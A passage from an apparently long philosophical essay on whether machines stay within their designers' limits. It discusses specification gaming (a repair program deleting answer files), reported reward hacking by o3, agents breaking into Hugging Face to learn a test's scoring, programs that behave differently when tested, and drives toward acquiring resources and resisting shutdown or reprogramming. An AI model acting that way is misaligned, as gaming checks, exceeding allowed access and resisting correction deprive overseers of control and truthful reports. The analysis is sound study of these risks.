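The best reply accepts his account of where human goals come from and applies it to machines. Nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing, and yet we don't say that a person's goals really belong to evolution or to their parents. If a particular history is enough to give a person goals, a machine with a particular history might acquire them too. PowerPlay is a very modest example. What it learns next depends on everything it has learned so far, so two copies that differed in a few early tasks could later take up quite different ones. An AI that worked for years in one laboratory, with a memory of its failures and of what its colleagues cared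 about, would have a much richer history to choose from. (Whether its choices would still be its designer's in some sense is a separate question.)

Wolfram could answer that such a machine's choices would have no value unless they happened to suit us. That is true if "value" means usefulness to people, but who benefits from the work is a separate question from who selects it. A good librarian can choose a book that a reader will love and would never have asked for. The reader's taste determines whether the choice was good, but the librarian made it. The AI in the research-idea experiments was attempting something like this, and the reviewers' later disappointment shows that it was not yet very good at it.

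A machine can also do part of the choosing without any knowledge of people. A program that ranked the 256 patterns by how hard they are to compress would have put rule 30 near the top. To turn this result into a useful product, it would also have needed to find out that somebody wanted random numbers.

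## How a free-acting system redirects its computation

AM and PowerPlay choose their own problems because their designers wanted them to. A system can also redirect its computation when its designer didn't want it to, since redirection includes any computation that the designer neither specified nor foresaw. Redirection can change the means to a goal, add an *instrumental goal* (one that a system pursues because it helps to achieve another), or replace the final goal. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a battery that stores more energy.

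| What is new | What the system might spend computation on |
|---|---|
| The means | A chemistry that nobody at the company had considered |
| An instrumental goal | Getting more computing time for its simulations |
| The final goal | Using as much lithium as possible, because the best batteries in its training all contained a lot of it |

New means require only premise R1 of the redirection argument, that a program can fix a goal and leave the steps open. New instrumental goals depend on R4, that a system able to act can gather data and resources and pose new problems. A new final goal is harder to explain, because pursuing one final goal seldom gives a system a reason to adopt another, but training can produce one. R3, that nobody can know the outcome without doing the work, matters in all three cases, because a designer who could work out the outcome beforehand might have foreseen the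 new means or goal.

### New means to the same goal

Samuel's checkers program already satisfies R1, so the interesting question is how far the steps can depart from anything the designer had in mind. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. (Lehman also ran the maze experiments with Stanley.)

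In 1994, Karl Sims published work on simulated creatures that could walk, swim and jump. When he first tried to evolve movement on land, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, instead of useful limbs. If a hypothetical creature 20 metres tall topples, its middle moves 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre a second over the test. A creature with clumsy legs might manage 0.3. In a 100-second test, the tall creature would have averaged 0.1 and the clumsy walker would have won. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

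GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, scores a repair by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate.

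Other searches found solutions that the researchers welcomed. One team looked for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk with each foot touching the ground for a given fraction of the time. The search found a way to walk with no foot ever touching the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Another team evolved networks to control a robot arm without knowing that a fault in the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long as usual but found a way to whip the elbow around so that the whole robot turned towards its target.

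Two researchers who evolved light-seeking robots found a likely reason why people don't foresee such solutions. People tend to think of designs that are easy to understand, while a search tends to find designs that many different settings produce. The textbook design steers gently towards the light and needs finely balanced settings. Many of the evolved robots spun their way there instead, which worked over a much larger range of settings. Suppose one setting in 100 produces useful spinning and one in 100,000 produces the textbook behaviour. A search that tries 1,000 settings at random will find about ten spinners, but has only a 1% chance of finding the textbook design.

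These accounts don't show how often searches surprise their designers. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions, and people rarely submit stories about searches that did what they expected.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has counted similar cases among language models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited weaknesses in the scoring or set-up in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked.

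### Could anyone have known?

Sims could have foreseen the falling towers if he had thought of them, since calculating a falling tower's speed takes one line of arithmetic. R3 is therefore false if it means that nobody can know an outcome without running the program. But there is no general method for predicting outcomes in advance.

A predictor that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as the program would, unless it has a faster computer. Suppose a predictor could work out in one second what any program will print in its first ten seconds. As in the halting argument, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then prints something different from the prediction. The program would finish in little more than a second, so the predictor would be wrong about it.

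*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what a program does on every possible input, with no time limit. Under the theorem, no general method can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of a program that adds 1 to any whole number. If a checker could always recognize such programs, we could use it to find out whether any program A ever stops. We would write a program B that takes a number *n*, runs A, and then returns *n* + 1. If A stops, B adds 1 to every number, and if A runs forever, B never returns anything. Checking B would therefore show whether A stops, which no method can do for every A. A similar argument works for other properties, regardless of the computer's speed.

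Some researchers have applied this theorem to AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) treats a system as aligned if a "judge function" accepts its outputs, and shows that no method can decide whether an arbitrary system passes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. This is true of a verifier that must judge every possible program correctly. But a designer usually wants to know about one program, and some programs are easy to understand. For example, anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints "Hello World" can tell what it will always do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise cautions that the theorem does not make every particular case impossible to decide.

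Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Suppose the checker approves 60 out of 100 safe programs and never approves an unsafe one. The designer has to give up the other 40 safe programs but can rely on the 60 that were approved. The theorem doesn't cover a program's structure, such as whether its description has more than 100 states, which a computer can count. These options are most useful to a designer who writes programs with checking in mind, but most neural networks come out of training in a form that is hard to check.

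Wolfram's *computational irreducibility* is a property of particular processes. A process is irreducible if there is no way to find its later states much faster than by going through all the steps in between. Some of the processes he studied, which repeatedly update a row of black and white cells, are clearly not irreducible. In rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If the row starts with a single black cell, the number of black cells after *n* steps is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of *n*. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, which has seven 1s, so a million steps leave 2⁷, or 128, black cells. Finding that number by running the rule would mean updating about a trillion cells.

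Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Wolfram believes there is none, but nobody has proved it. We can still know some things about rule 30 without running it. Black can spread by only one cell a step in each direction, so after 1,000 steps, any cell more than 1,000 places from the starting cell must still be white. A designer who only needs to know that a system will stay within some limit may be able to show this without predicting anything else.

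Lehman and colleagues cite the unpredictability of programs to explain how algorithms can surprise the people who write them. This unpredictability probably explains some of their cases, but not the tower or the empty list, where the researchers had all the information they needed and hadn't considered those solutions. R3 is best read as a claim about practice. For many programs, nobody knows a shortcut, and even when one exists, people may not know which outcome to check for.

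### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Someone can also know how a computation will end without knowing how it will get there. This is the idea behind *Vingean uncertainty*, which Yudkowsky named after Vinge. An observer who knew the ratings of Carlsen and the chess program Komodo could expect Komodo to score about 94% against Carlsen. But if she can guess each of Komodo's moves correctly 70% of the time, her chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.7⁴⁰, or about one in 1.6 million. If she could always guess them all, she could play as well as Komodo.

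Her prediction depends on knowing Komodo's goal. If someone had reversed the sign of its score, as in give-away checkers, she should expect it to lose. She can also predict only what the goal covers. She can be fairly confident that Komodo will win, but not that it will still have its queen. This doesn't matter in chess, but in other activities people often care a lot about things the goal leaves out. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted that it would make an enormous number of bottles without predicting that he would go bankrupt.

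*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. We might know which goal its designers successfully gave it. If it began as a copy of a human mind, we might expect it to keep that person's motives. Or we might work out which instrumental goals would be useful to it almost regardless of its final goal. The third way works even if we don't know the final goal, and it is the main argument for R4.

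### Why more computing power helps with almost anything

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to acquire both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks, because its goal does not rule out theft.

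The robot would also have a reason to improve its own program, because a single improvement would help it in every later game. It would divide its computing power among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each, the rule from economics that Simon looked for in Milwaukee. It would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could not win games while unplugged. And it would resist being reprogrammed to play both chess and checkers, because that would leave less time for chess.

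Self-improvement helps a system get more done only if it has enough time left to use the extra speed. Suppose a system has 100 days to work on a problem and can double its speed by spending the first ten days on its own program. In the remaining 90 days, it can do 180 days' work at its original speed. If it has only 15 days, the same improvement leaves five, in which it can do only ten days' work, so it should start on the problem immediately. In general, whatever the problem, spending *c* days to become *k* times faster gets more done if the system has more than *ck*/(*k* − 1) days, which is 20 days in this example.

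Bostrom calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be any of ten possible outcomes. If it can bring about two of them with its present resources and eight with more, acquiring the resources raises its chance of being able to achieve its goal from 20% to 80%. The philosopher Gallow remarks that Bostrom urges humility about what a superintelligence's final goals will be, but not about the means it will use.

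The example treats the goal as randomly chosen, but designers choose goals deliberately and can choose one that doesn't fit the pattern. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares find Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but describe them as primarily philosophical, and they set out to provide a mathematical model. Such a model can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real systems meet them.

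One of these assumptions is that the system plans. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and parts of his argument require some ability to predict their effects. The actions it considers must also include ways of getting resources. Samuel's checkers program searched only through moves on the board, so it could not have found a plan to ask IBM for another hour of computer time.

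Another assumption is that more resources are worth the effort of acquiring them. Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable experts may not need much intelligence of its own, and that equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything within an agent's reach. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. But he expects an agent to value greater intelligence very highly in at least one special case, when its goals have few limits and it could become the first superintelligence.

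If an agent started to acquire resources, Wiener's worry about slow human correction would apply. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that existing hardware could in principle run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. At that speed, a minute's hesitation by the owner would give the machine almost a week to think. This figure is an estimate, and nobody has measured such a speed in an actual system.

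In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported the following month that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test scored them. Knowing how a test works is an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, because it helps with any task that somebody scores. R4 now has evidence from a real incident as well as from thought experiments, though a single incident doesn't establish that agents generally seek computing power or resist correction.

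### Small tasks and limited resources

Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, replies to Omohundro and Bostrom that a service does a bounded task with a bounded amount of time and computing power, then delivers the result. If it has an hour to translate a manual, it gains nothing from an improvement to its own program that takes ten days, from money that would arrive next week, or from surviving after it has delivered the translation. Such bounds remove much of the incentive to acquire resources, however capable the service is.

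Limiting the goal alone may not stop a system from acquiring more resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then check again, and acquire more resources to keep checking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each inspection has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any remaining problem. The first inspection raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If inspecting has no downside for the agent, it always has a reason to inspect again.

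If each inspection carries a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, however, the agent should stop after one. On a machine that makes the penalty 1,000 times smaller, it should stop after four. Even a small penalty therefore greatly reduces the checking, as would an instruction to stop once the chance of success reached 99%. The designer has to include one or the other because the number 32 doesn't limit the checking.

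Drexler's reply is convincing for a single task with firm limits, but less so when people join many small tasks together. Suppose a company asks a service every Monday to plan the coming week, and lets it keep its notes from previous weeks. Each plan is a bounded task. But if the company rewards the service for profits over the year, a plan to buy more computers this week could score well because of the profits they would bring in November.

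People also have a reason to relax the limits. In the 100-day example, a system that is not allowed to improve itself loses the equivalent of 80 days' work. A company that forbids the improvement has to decide that the extra control is worth more than that work, and its competitors may decide otherwise.

### How training can produce a different goal

Even if the designer sets sensible limits, training may not produce a system with the goal the designer intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. People who train a neural network don't write the rules it follows. They choose a score, and a training program searches for a network that scores well. The paper calls the training program the *base optimizer* and its score the *base objective*.

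The resulting network may just apply good rules of thumb, or it may carry out a search of its own, generating possible plans and ranking them by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that searches this way a *mesa-optimizer*, and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Nobody writes the mesa-objective; training keeps it because networks that use it score well on the training tasks.

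Something can serve a purpose without searching for a way to achieve it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so. Similarly, a plant follows rules that evolution selected. Human beings, however, can make plans to get what they want, and what they want often differs from what evolution selected for. For example, some people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy that wouldn't survive intense scrutiny.

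Their main example of a mismatched goal is a maze. Suppose designers reward a network for reaching the door, and every door in training is red. If nothing else in training is red, a network that searches for a way to the nearest red object will get the same perfect score as one that searches for a way to the door. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the network that searches for red objects will skilfully find its way to the chair.

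A faster computer does not help tell the two networks apart, because they get exactly the same score whether they are trained on a million mazes with red doors or a billion. If one maze in 100 has a blue door and a red chair, the network that looks for red objects scores only 99%, so the training program can favor the other. To include such a maze, the designer has to think of it or vary the mazes enough that one turns up by chance.

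Lehman and colleagues describe simpler networks that went wrong in a similar way. Researchers were trying to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. But they always presented food and poison alternately, and some of the best networks just alternated between eating and not eating, regardless of the object. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

Those networks had only a rule of thumb, so we still need a reason why training would produce one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model. They measure the work of a search in bits, where each bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply *P* bits altogether and the network will face *N* different situations, each of which requires a completely different response. If training spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that can do *x* bits of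 searching for itself in each situation, the total for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The training program has to divide the rest of its work among all *N* situations, while the network only has to deal with the one it is in. For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a network that can do 50 bits of searching takes 500.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, rules of thumb only | Bits per situation, with built-in search |
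|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 5 | 200 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50.5 |

Rules of thumb are better than built-in search below ten situations and worse above ten. Faster training matters at first, because a training program needs to supply at least 500 bits to build the search. After that, more training raises both columns by the same amount, so the break-even point stays at ten situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it gives a reason to expect built-in search in systems that must handle a great variety of problems, which are also the systems people would most like to have.

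For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues suggest, much as Drexler does, that many narrow services might be safer than one general system. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, during training. A penalty on program length would instead favour search, because a program that can search any maze may be shorter than a list of turns for one complicated maze.

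Training might also fail to find a built-in search procedure even when one would be useful. It usually improves a network by small changes, and half of a search procedure may be useless. The network would then have to perform the same or worse for a while before it improved, like a robot leaving a dead end in Lehman and Stanley's maze.

Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments but no demonstration. They thought that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers and that the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, so we can infer little about current ones from that judgement.

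Testing a system's behaviour may not reveal which goal it has. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, tried to eliminate any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test, but programs evolved that did not copy themselves during the test and copied themselves quickly afterwards. Nothing suggests that these programs ran a search or had a goal. If programs that simple can pass a test and behave differently outside it, a network that plans could presumably do so too.

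Researchers can instead look inside the network. According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is searching depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't by itself rule out finding the answer. But when they wrote, nobody had a precise general definition of an optimizer, and researchers could understand only a little of a neural network's inner workings.

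## Whether an unforeseen computation is still the designer's

Suppose researchers learn to read a network's goal from its internal structure and find that the maze network's goal is to reach red objects, not doors. Its designers caused this by choosing mazes in which every door was red, but they didn't intend it. Premise D1 of the designer-limit argument, that a computer does only what its program specifies, doesn't distinguish between causing and intending. A designer can limit what a machine does by causing its behaviour, intending it, foreseeing it, or being able to stop it. A machine can be within its designer's limits in one of these senses and outside them in another.

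### One chess program, four kinds of limit

Deep Blue is a good test case. Its programmers chose winning as its goal, but they couldn't have found its moves themselves.

| How the programmers might limit Deep Blue | Its attempt to win | A particular strong move |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | Yes | Yes, together with Kasparov's moves |
| Intending it | Yes | Only as a means to winning |
| Foreseeing it | Yes | No |
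| Being able to stop it | Yes | Yes, but without knowing whether they should |

Each of Deep Blue's moves followed from its program, its circuits and the position on the board. Kasparov helped to cause the moves too, since Deep Blue would have replied differently to different play. The causes also include the programmers' teachers and whoever invented chess. Programmers help to cause the behaviour of any program they could write, even one that bankrupts its owner, so causing a machine's behaviour is a very weak kind of limit on it.

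The programmers intended Deep Blue to win, and to choose its moves by searching. We could say they also intended each move as a means to winning, much as a client intends a lawyer to use whatever arguments will win the case. But a similar program, playing against another computer, could find a sequence of moves that makes its opponent crash. This would achieve the goal as the programmers wrote it, though they presumably meant the program to win by playing better chess.

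As with Komodo, Deep Blue's programmers could expect good results without being able to predict its moves. In principle, they could have worked out a move by following the program by hand. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to do the same. Wiener warned about this delay, writing that understanding a machine might not come "within any given number of years or generations."

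A person sat at the board and moved the pieces for Deep Blue, so stopping it was easy, but knowing when to stop it was much harder. A programmer who vetoed every move he couldn't see the point of would have made the program play closer to his own level. Wiener compared this kind of difficulty to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he can't sense where his limbs are, so he can't stay standing.

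### Samuel's subsidiary intentions

Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He also claimed, in the extract in Today in Science History, that a machine can't do anything "until it has been instructed as to how to proceed."

As a claim about causes, this is very strong. It also covers learning, because the weights in Samuel's checkers program and any surprising moves it made came from his procedure and the games the program played.

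It is weaker as a claim about intentions. A man may intend to pay off his debts without realizing that he can do so only by selling his house. Selling the house follows from his intention, but he doesn't intend to sell it, and he might prefer to stay in debt once he finds out. Similarly, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory intended to make as many bottles as possible, but he didn't intend the mountain of unsaleable bottles that followed.

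Samuel's phrase also requires a subsidiary intention to meet two conditions. It has to start from something the programmer intends, and it has to follow by rules the programmer specified. The network that looks for red objects meets only the second condition, because its training program followed its rules exactly but produced a goal that conflicts with what the designers wanted. Samuel's exception for malfunctions doesn't apply, since nothing malfunctioned. The difference between the two conditions was easy to overlook in 1960 because Samuel had written his program's goal himself, including its plus or minus sign.

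His claim doesn't address whether a programmer can foresee what a machine will do or stop it in time. Wiener worried about both, and his most alarming example was a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country didn't survive. Its programmers would have caused every step and chosen the goal, but they would not have foreseen what the goal required and could not call back the missiles.

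The machine in this example does not need a will of its own. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, preferred Wiener's earlier view that machines have no independent will. But that view is compatible with Wiener's later fears, because a machine without a will can still act too fast for anyone to stop it. Samuel also pointed to the great good that computers had done by 1981. That is fair evidence about the computers of the time, few of which could do much harm before someone noticed.

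Samuel thought his critics had to believe either that magic exists or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Many philosophers accept something like the second option without concluding that the will is an illusion, because they think a person's decisions can have causes and still be that person's own. If causing someone's intentions were enough to own them, a child's intentions would belong to her parents. A designer has a better claim than a parent, but only where the designer deliberately chose the machine's goal.

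D1 is therefore true if "specifies" means "causes", but in that sense it doesn't support the designer-limit argument. That a machine's behaviour follows from its program doesn't limit how useful or harmful the behaviour can be. The argument holds only if designers intend or foresee the results, and they often don't.

### The Lovelace test

In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a way to tell when a machine has really originated something. They thought Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encouraged programmers to build shallow tricks. Their own test depends on what the machine's designer can explain. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) lists three conditions:

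1. The machine produces some output.
2. It does so by a process that it could repeat.
3. The designer can't explain how it produced the output.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) states the last condition more exactly: neither the designer nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain the output from the machine's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The second condition rules out lucky accidents. In a passage that *The Lovelace Test Responds* quotes from the paper, a robot assembling a car attaches the spare tire to the bumper because of a bug or hardware fault, and some designers see this as the start of a new kind of car. Bringsjord and colleagues would not credit the robot with inventing it.

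In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks accepts that programs often produce results nobody anticipated. The test is whether the programmer can explain them "looking back". By this standard, the tall creatures that fell over in Sims's simulation were not original, because Sims could explain them as soon as he saw them.

Deep Blue is harder to judge. Its programmers could explain any move by saying that the program searched for the best score and found this move. If that is enough, Deep Blue fails the test, but so would every other machine, because any result can be traced back to the program in this way. If the programmers also have to explain why this move scored better than the others, they might have to follow the search through billions of positions. Deep Blue would then pass if they had a lifetime to do this by hand and fail if they had 1,200 years, although the move is the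 same in both cases.

The main objection is that the test measures the designers' knowledge rather than the machine's originality. Suppose two laboratories run identical copies of a program, and both copies write the same poem. One laboratory understands in detail how the program works, while the other has lost its records and the staff who could explain it. Taken literally, the test could count the second copy as original and the first as unoriginal. If someone found the missing records, the second copy would no longer count as original. The same standard would be odd for people, because a complete explanation of how Ramanujan's brain arrived at a theorem would not show that anyone else had thought of it.

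A defender could reply that the test at least guards against cheating, since a designer who planted the output could easily explain it. Bringsjord described such a check in an interview with Mind Matters (2020). A machine that wrote the right sort of novel would get his attention, he said, but he would then have to make sure that nobody had stored the novel, or passages of it, in the machine beforehand. The precaution is sensible, but we can check for a stored novel directly. A program without one could still write an original novel even if its designers understood the program perfectly.

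In 2014, Mark Riedl proposed a version of the test that doesn't depend on the designer's ignorance. A human judge sets requirements in ordinary language, such as a story about a lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the dark, and the machine has to produce something that meets them. This is a more practical test of ability, but it shows little about the designer's limits. Because a person again chooses the question, a machine could pass every time without providing any evidence against D4.

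### Ghosts in the machine

The opposite mistake to Samuel's is to imagine that a program can step outside its own code and judge it. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a common objection to friendly AI, that an AI able to modify its own code would remove any constraints its programmers gave it. He asks where the decision to remove them would come from.

Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with a beginner's program to add up the price of some apples and carrots. The student's program printed the totals before calculating them, so it always printed zero. The student thought the computer should have put the instructions in the right order, because it was obvious what he wanted. One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that in some programming languages the computer does work out the order. But it can do so only because someone built that ability into the language.

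Yudkowsky argues that no "ghost" inside the machine reads the program and decides whether to follow it. Deep Blue played better than its programmers by running their code, not by ignoring it when it saw a better move. Removing a program's constraints doesn't release a free mind either, since a computer chip told to do whatever it wants does nothing.

This refutes the usual reason for the objection, but the AI might still remove its constraints. Suppose a program runs a bottle factory and ranks possible changes to its own code by how many bottles they would produce. A separate rule stops production at 10,000 bottles a day, and without it the factory could make 50,000. If the program can edit the rule, and nothing in its ranking counts against doing so, deleting the rule scores five times as high as keeping it. Its code would therefore lead it to delete the rule. Yudkowsky argues that a friendly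 AI's conscience should be part of whatever computes its decisions from the start, not an addition to a selfish AI.

Another reader described a subtler failure. A robot's programmers roughly translate an instruction not to harm people into the rule "if you see a human, don't exert big forces on it". To finish a job that involves pushing something heavy, the robot adjusts its vision software so that it doesn't see the human, which lets it push without breaking the rule as written.

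*Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* objects that Yudkowsky ignores machine learning, in which programmers write only a "seed program" that learns from its situation and alters its own code. This is a good objection to the view that programmers intend or foresee everything a program does, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about causes, which already includes whatever the program takes in from the world. A learning program's later code depends partly on data that no programmer has seen, but its earlier code still determines what it does with that data.

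### Whether a final goal can change

A program that can judge changes to its code only by standards it already has may seem unable to ever change its final goal. Bostrom took roughly this view in 1998. He argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it wouldn't change its most fundamental values later. He thought the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and choose a worthier goal was, at most, true of human psychology. He wrote that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

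The second half of this argument is stronger because the bench-maker has the same reason to keep its goal as Omohundro's chess robot has to resist reprogramming. The first half depends on how easy it is to make a serious mistake. Suppose the creators must get 20 features of a goal right, and an error in any one would be serious. If they have an independent 99% chance of getting each feature right, their chance of avoiding a serious mistake is 82%. If the chance for each feature is 95%, that falls to 36%. The maze with red doors also suggests how someone could build a bench-maker without choosing to.

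Even a system that values only its present goal might agree to change it. Suppose the bench-maker's owner threatens to switch it off unless it accepts a new goal that gives equal weight to benches and tables. It expects to make no benches if it refuses and half a million if it accepts, so accepting serves its present goal better. The owner could also retrain it without asking, which Bostrom's argument doesn't cover because it concerns only what a system would choose.

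By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch thinks a general intelligence must be free to choose and revise its own problems, because its distinctive ability is to create new explanations, and nobody can specify in advance where these will lead. Simon's move from Milwaukee's playgrounds to decision-making in general fits this view well, since he might never have reached the second question if he had been unable to drop the first.

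But Simon changed his problem without obviously changing his final goal, which may have been to understand how people behave. Deutsch's argument strongly supports letting a system revise the questions it asks. To show that the system must also be able to revise its final goal, he needs to claim that goals are ideas like any others, and that a mind able to criticize ideas can also criticize its goals. This is plausible for people, since someone might start giving to charity to impress the neighbours and come to care about the people it helps.

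Yudkowsky's point about ghosts doesn't rule this out. A mind can use its other standards to criticize and revise one of them, then use the revised standard to criticize another. If each revision kept 90% of the existing standards, chosen at random, only about 12% of the original ones would remain after 20 revisions. Every step would follow from the mind's state at the time, without a ghost intervening. Bostrom's bench-maker would never begin this process, because it judges everything by a single standard that it has no reason to revise.

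The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of mind are possible. Deutsch would have to show that a system with a fixed final goal can't be generally intelligent. Current AI systems are some evidence against this, since they can do many kinds of research while people set the priorities. He could answer that they aren't general intelligences, but if his only reason is that they don't choose their own problems, his claim becomes true by definition and has no bearing on how capable or dangerous a system with a fixed goal could be.

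### The intelligent slave

Wiener's comparison with slavery falls between these two views. He thought slavery was bad because it was cruel, but also that it contradicted itself. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was the clever Greek philosopher in ancient Rome who belonged to a less intelligent master and must often have dominated him instead of obeying his wishes.

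If Wiener meant that an intelligent slave will want to be free, the comparison is weak. The Greek philosopher had desires of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine needn't have desires that conflict with its owner's. Bostrom's remark about human psychology is a good answer to this version of the argument.

The comparison works much better if it is about knowledge. Suppose the philosopher slave is completely loyal, and his master asks him which of 100 business deals to make. The slave reads all the contracts and recommends three, and the master picks one. The master made the final decision, but the slave eliminated 97 of the choices, and the master can't tell whether the slave was right to do so without reading the contracts himself. The more intelligent the slave is than his master, the less the master can check. A machine could serve its owner's intentions perfectly and still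 leave the owner unable to foresee what it will do or to know when to stop it.

A slave's complete obedience can also mean obeying either the master's words or his wishes. The beginner's program obeyed the student's words and printed zero. To obey his wishes, it would have had to work out what he was trying to do and depart from what he had written. A very intelligent machine would be more useful if it could do this, but its owner would then have to trust its interpretation.

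### Evolution as a designer

Natural selection produced human beings by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, yet people become monks, use contraceptives and adopt other people's children. This comparison appeals to people who think machines could outgrow their designers' goals. It holds only in part under the four senses of limitation, because evolution helped to cause human drives but never intended or foresaw anything, and it can't stop anyone from doing something. A monk therefore hasn't defied anybody's intention, so human evolution has no exact parallel to an AI that abandons the goal its designers gave it.

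The comparison is most useful as a warning to designers who train a system by its score, because the system may learn a goal that stops matching the score when conditions change. For most of human history, a desire for sex tended to produce children, so evolution could favour the desire without giving people any wish to have as many descendants as possible. Reliable contraception then separated sex from having children, much as the blue door separated looking for doors from looking for red objects.

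Designers can reduce this risk in ways that evolution can't. The contraceptive pill came into use around 1960, less than three generations ago, so natural selection has had hardly any time to respond. An engineer who notices that a network prefers red chairs to blue doors can change the mazes and retrain it the same week. She can also test the network on situations that haven't arisen yet. Training adjusts the network's connections directly, whereas genes influence an adult's aims only through decades of growth and upbringing, which can include teachings, such as those of a monastery, that no gene contains.

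It's also unclear how far people have escaped their drives. Someone on hunger strike still feels hungry, and loyalty to a cause may draw on feelings that evolution favoured because they held groups together. This looks more like one inherited drive overruling another, with the help of ideas learned from other people, than like a mind choosing its aims from nothing. It fits Deutsch's view that people can revise their aims, but it also fits Yudkowsky's, since people revise them using what was already there.

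Machines may have none of the drives that people inherited. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* analyzes how an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. In the discussion of his essay on ghosts, one reader feared that AIs would have to endure a lot of human hatred. Another answered that evolution programmed people to return hatred, and that not every mind does so. A machine has no such history, so it needn't resent taking orders. That argument is less reassuring for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do resent it.

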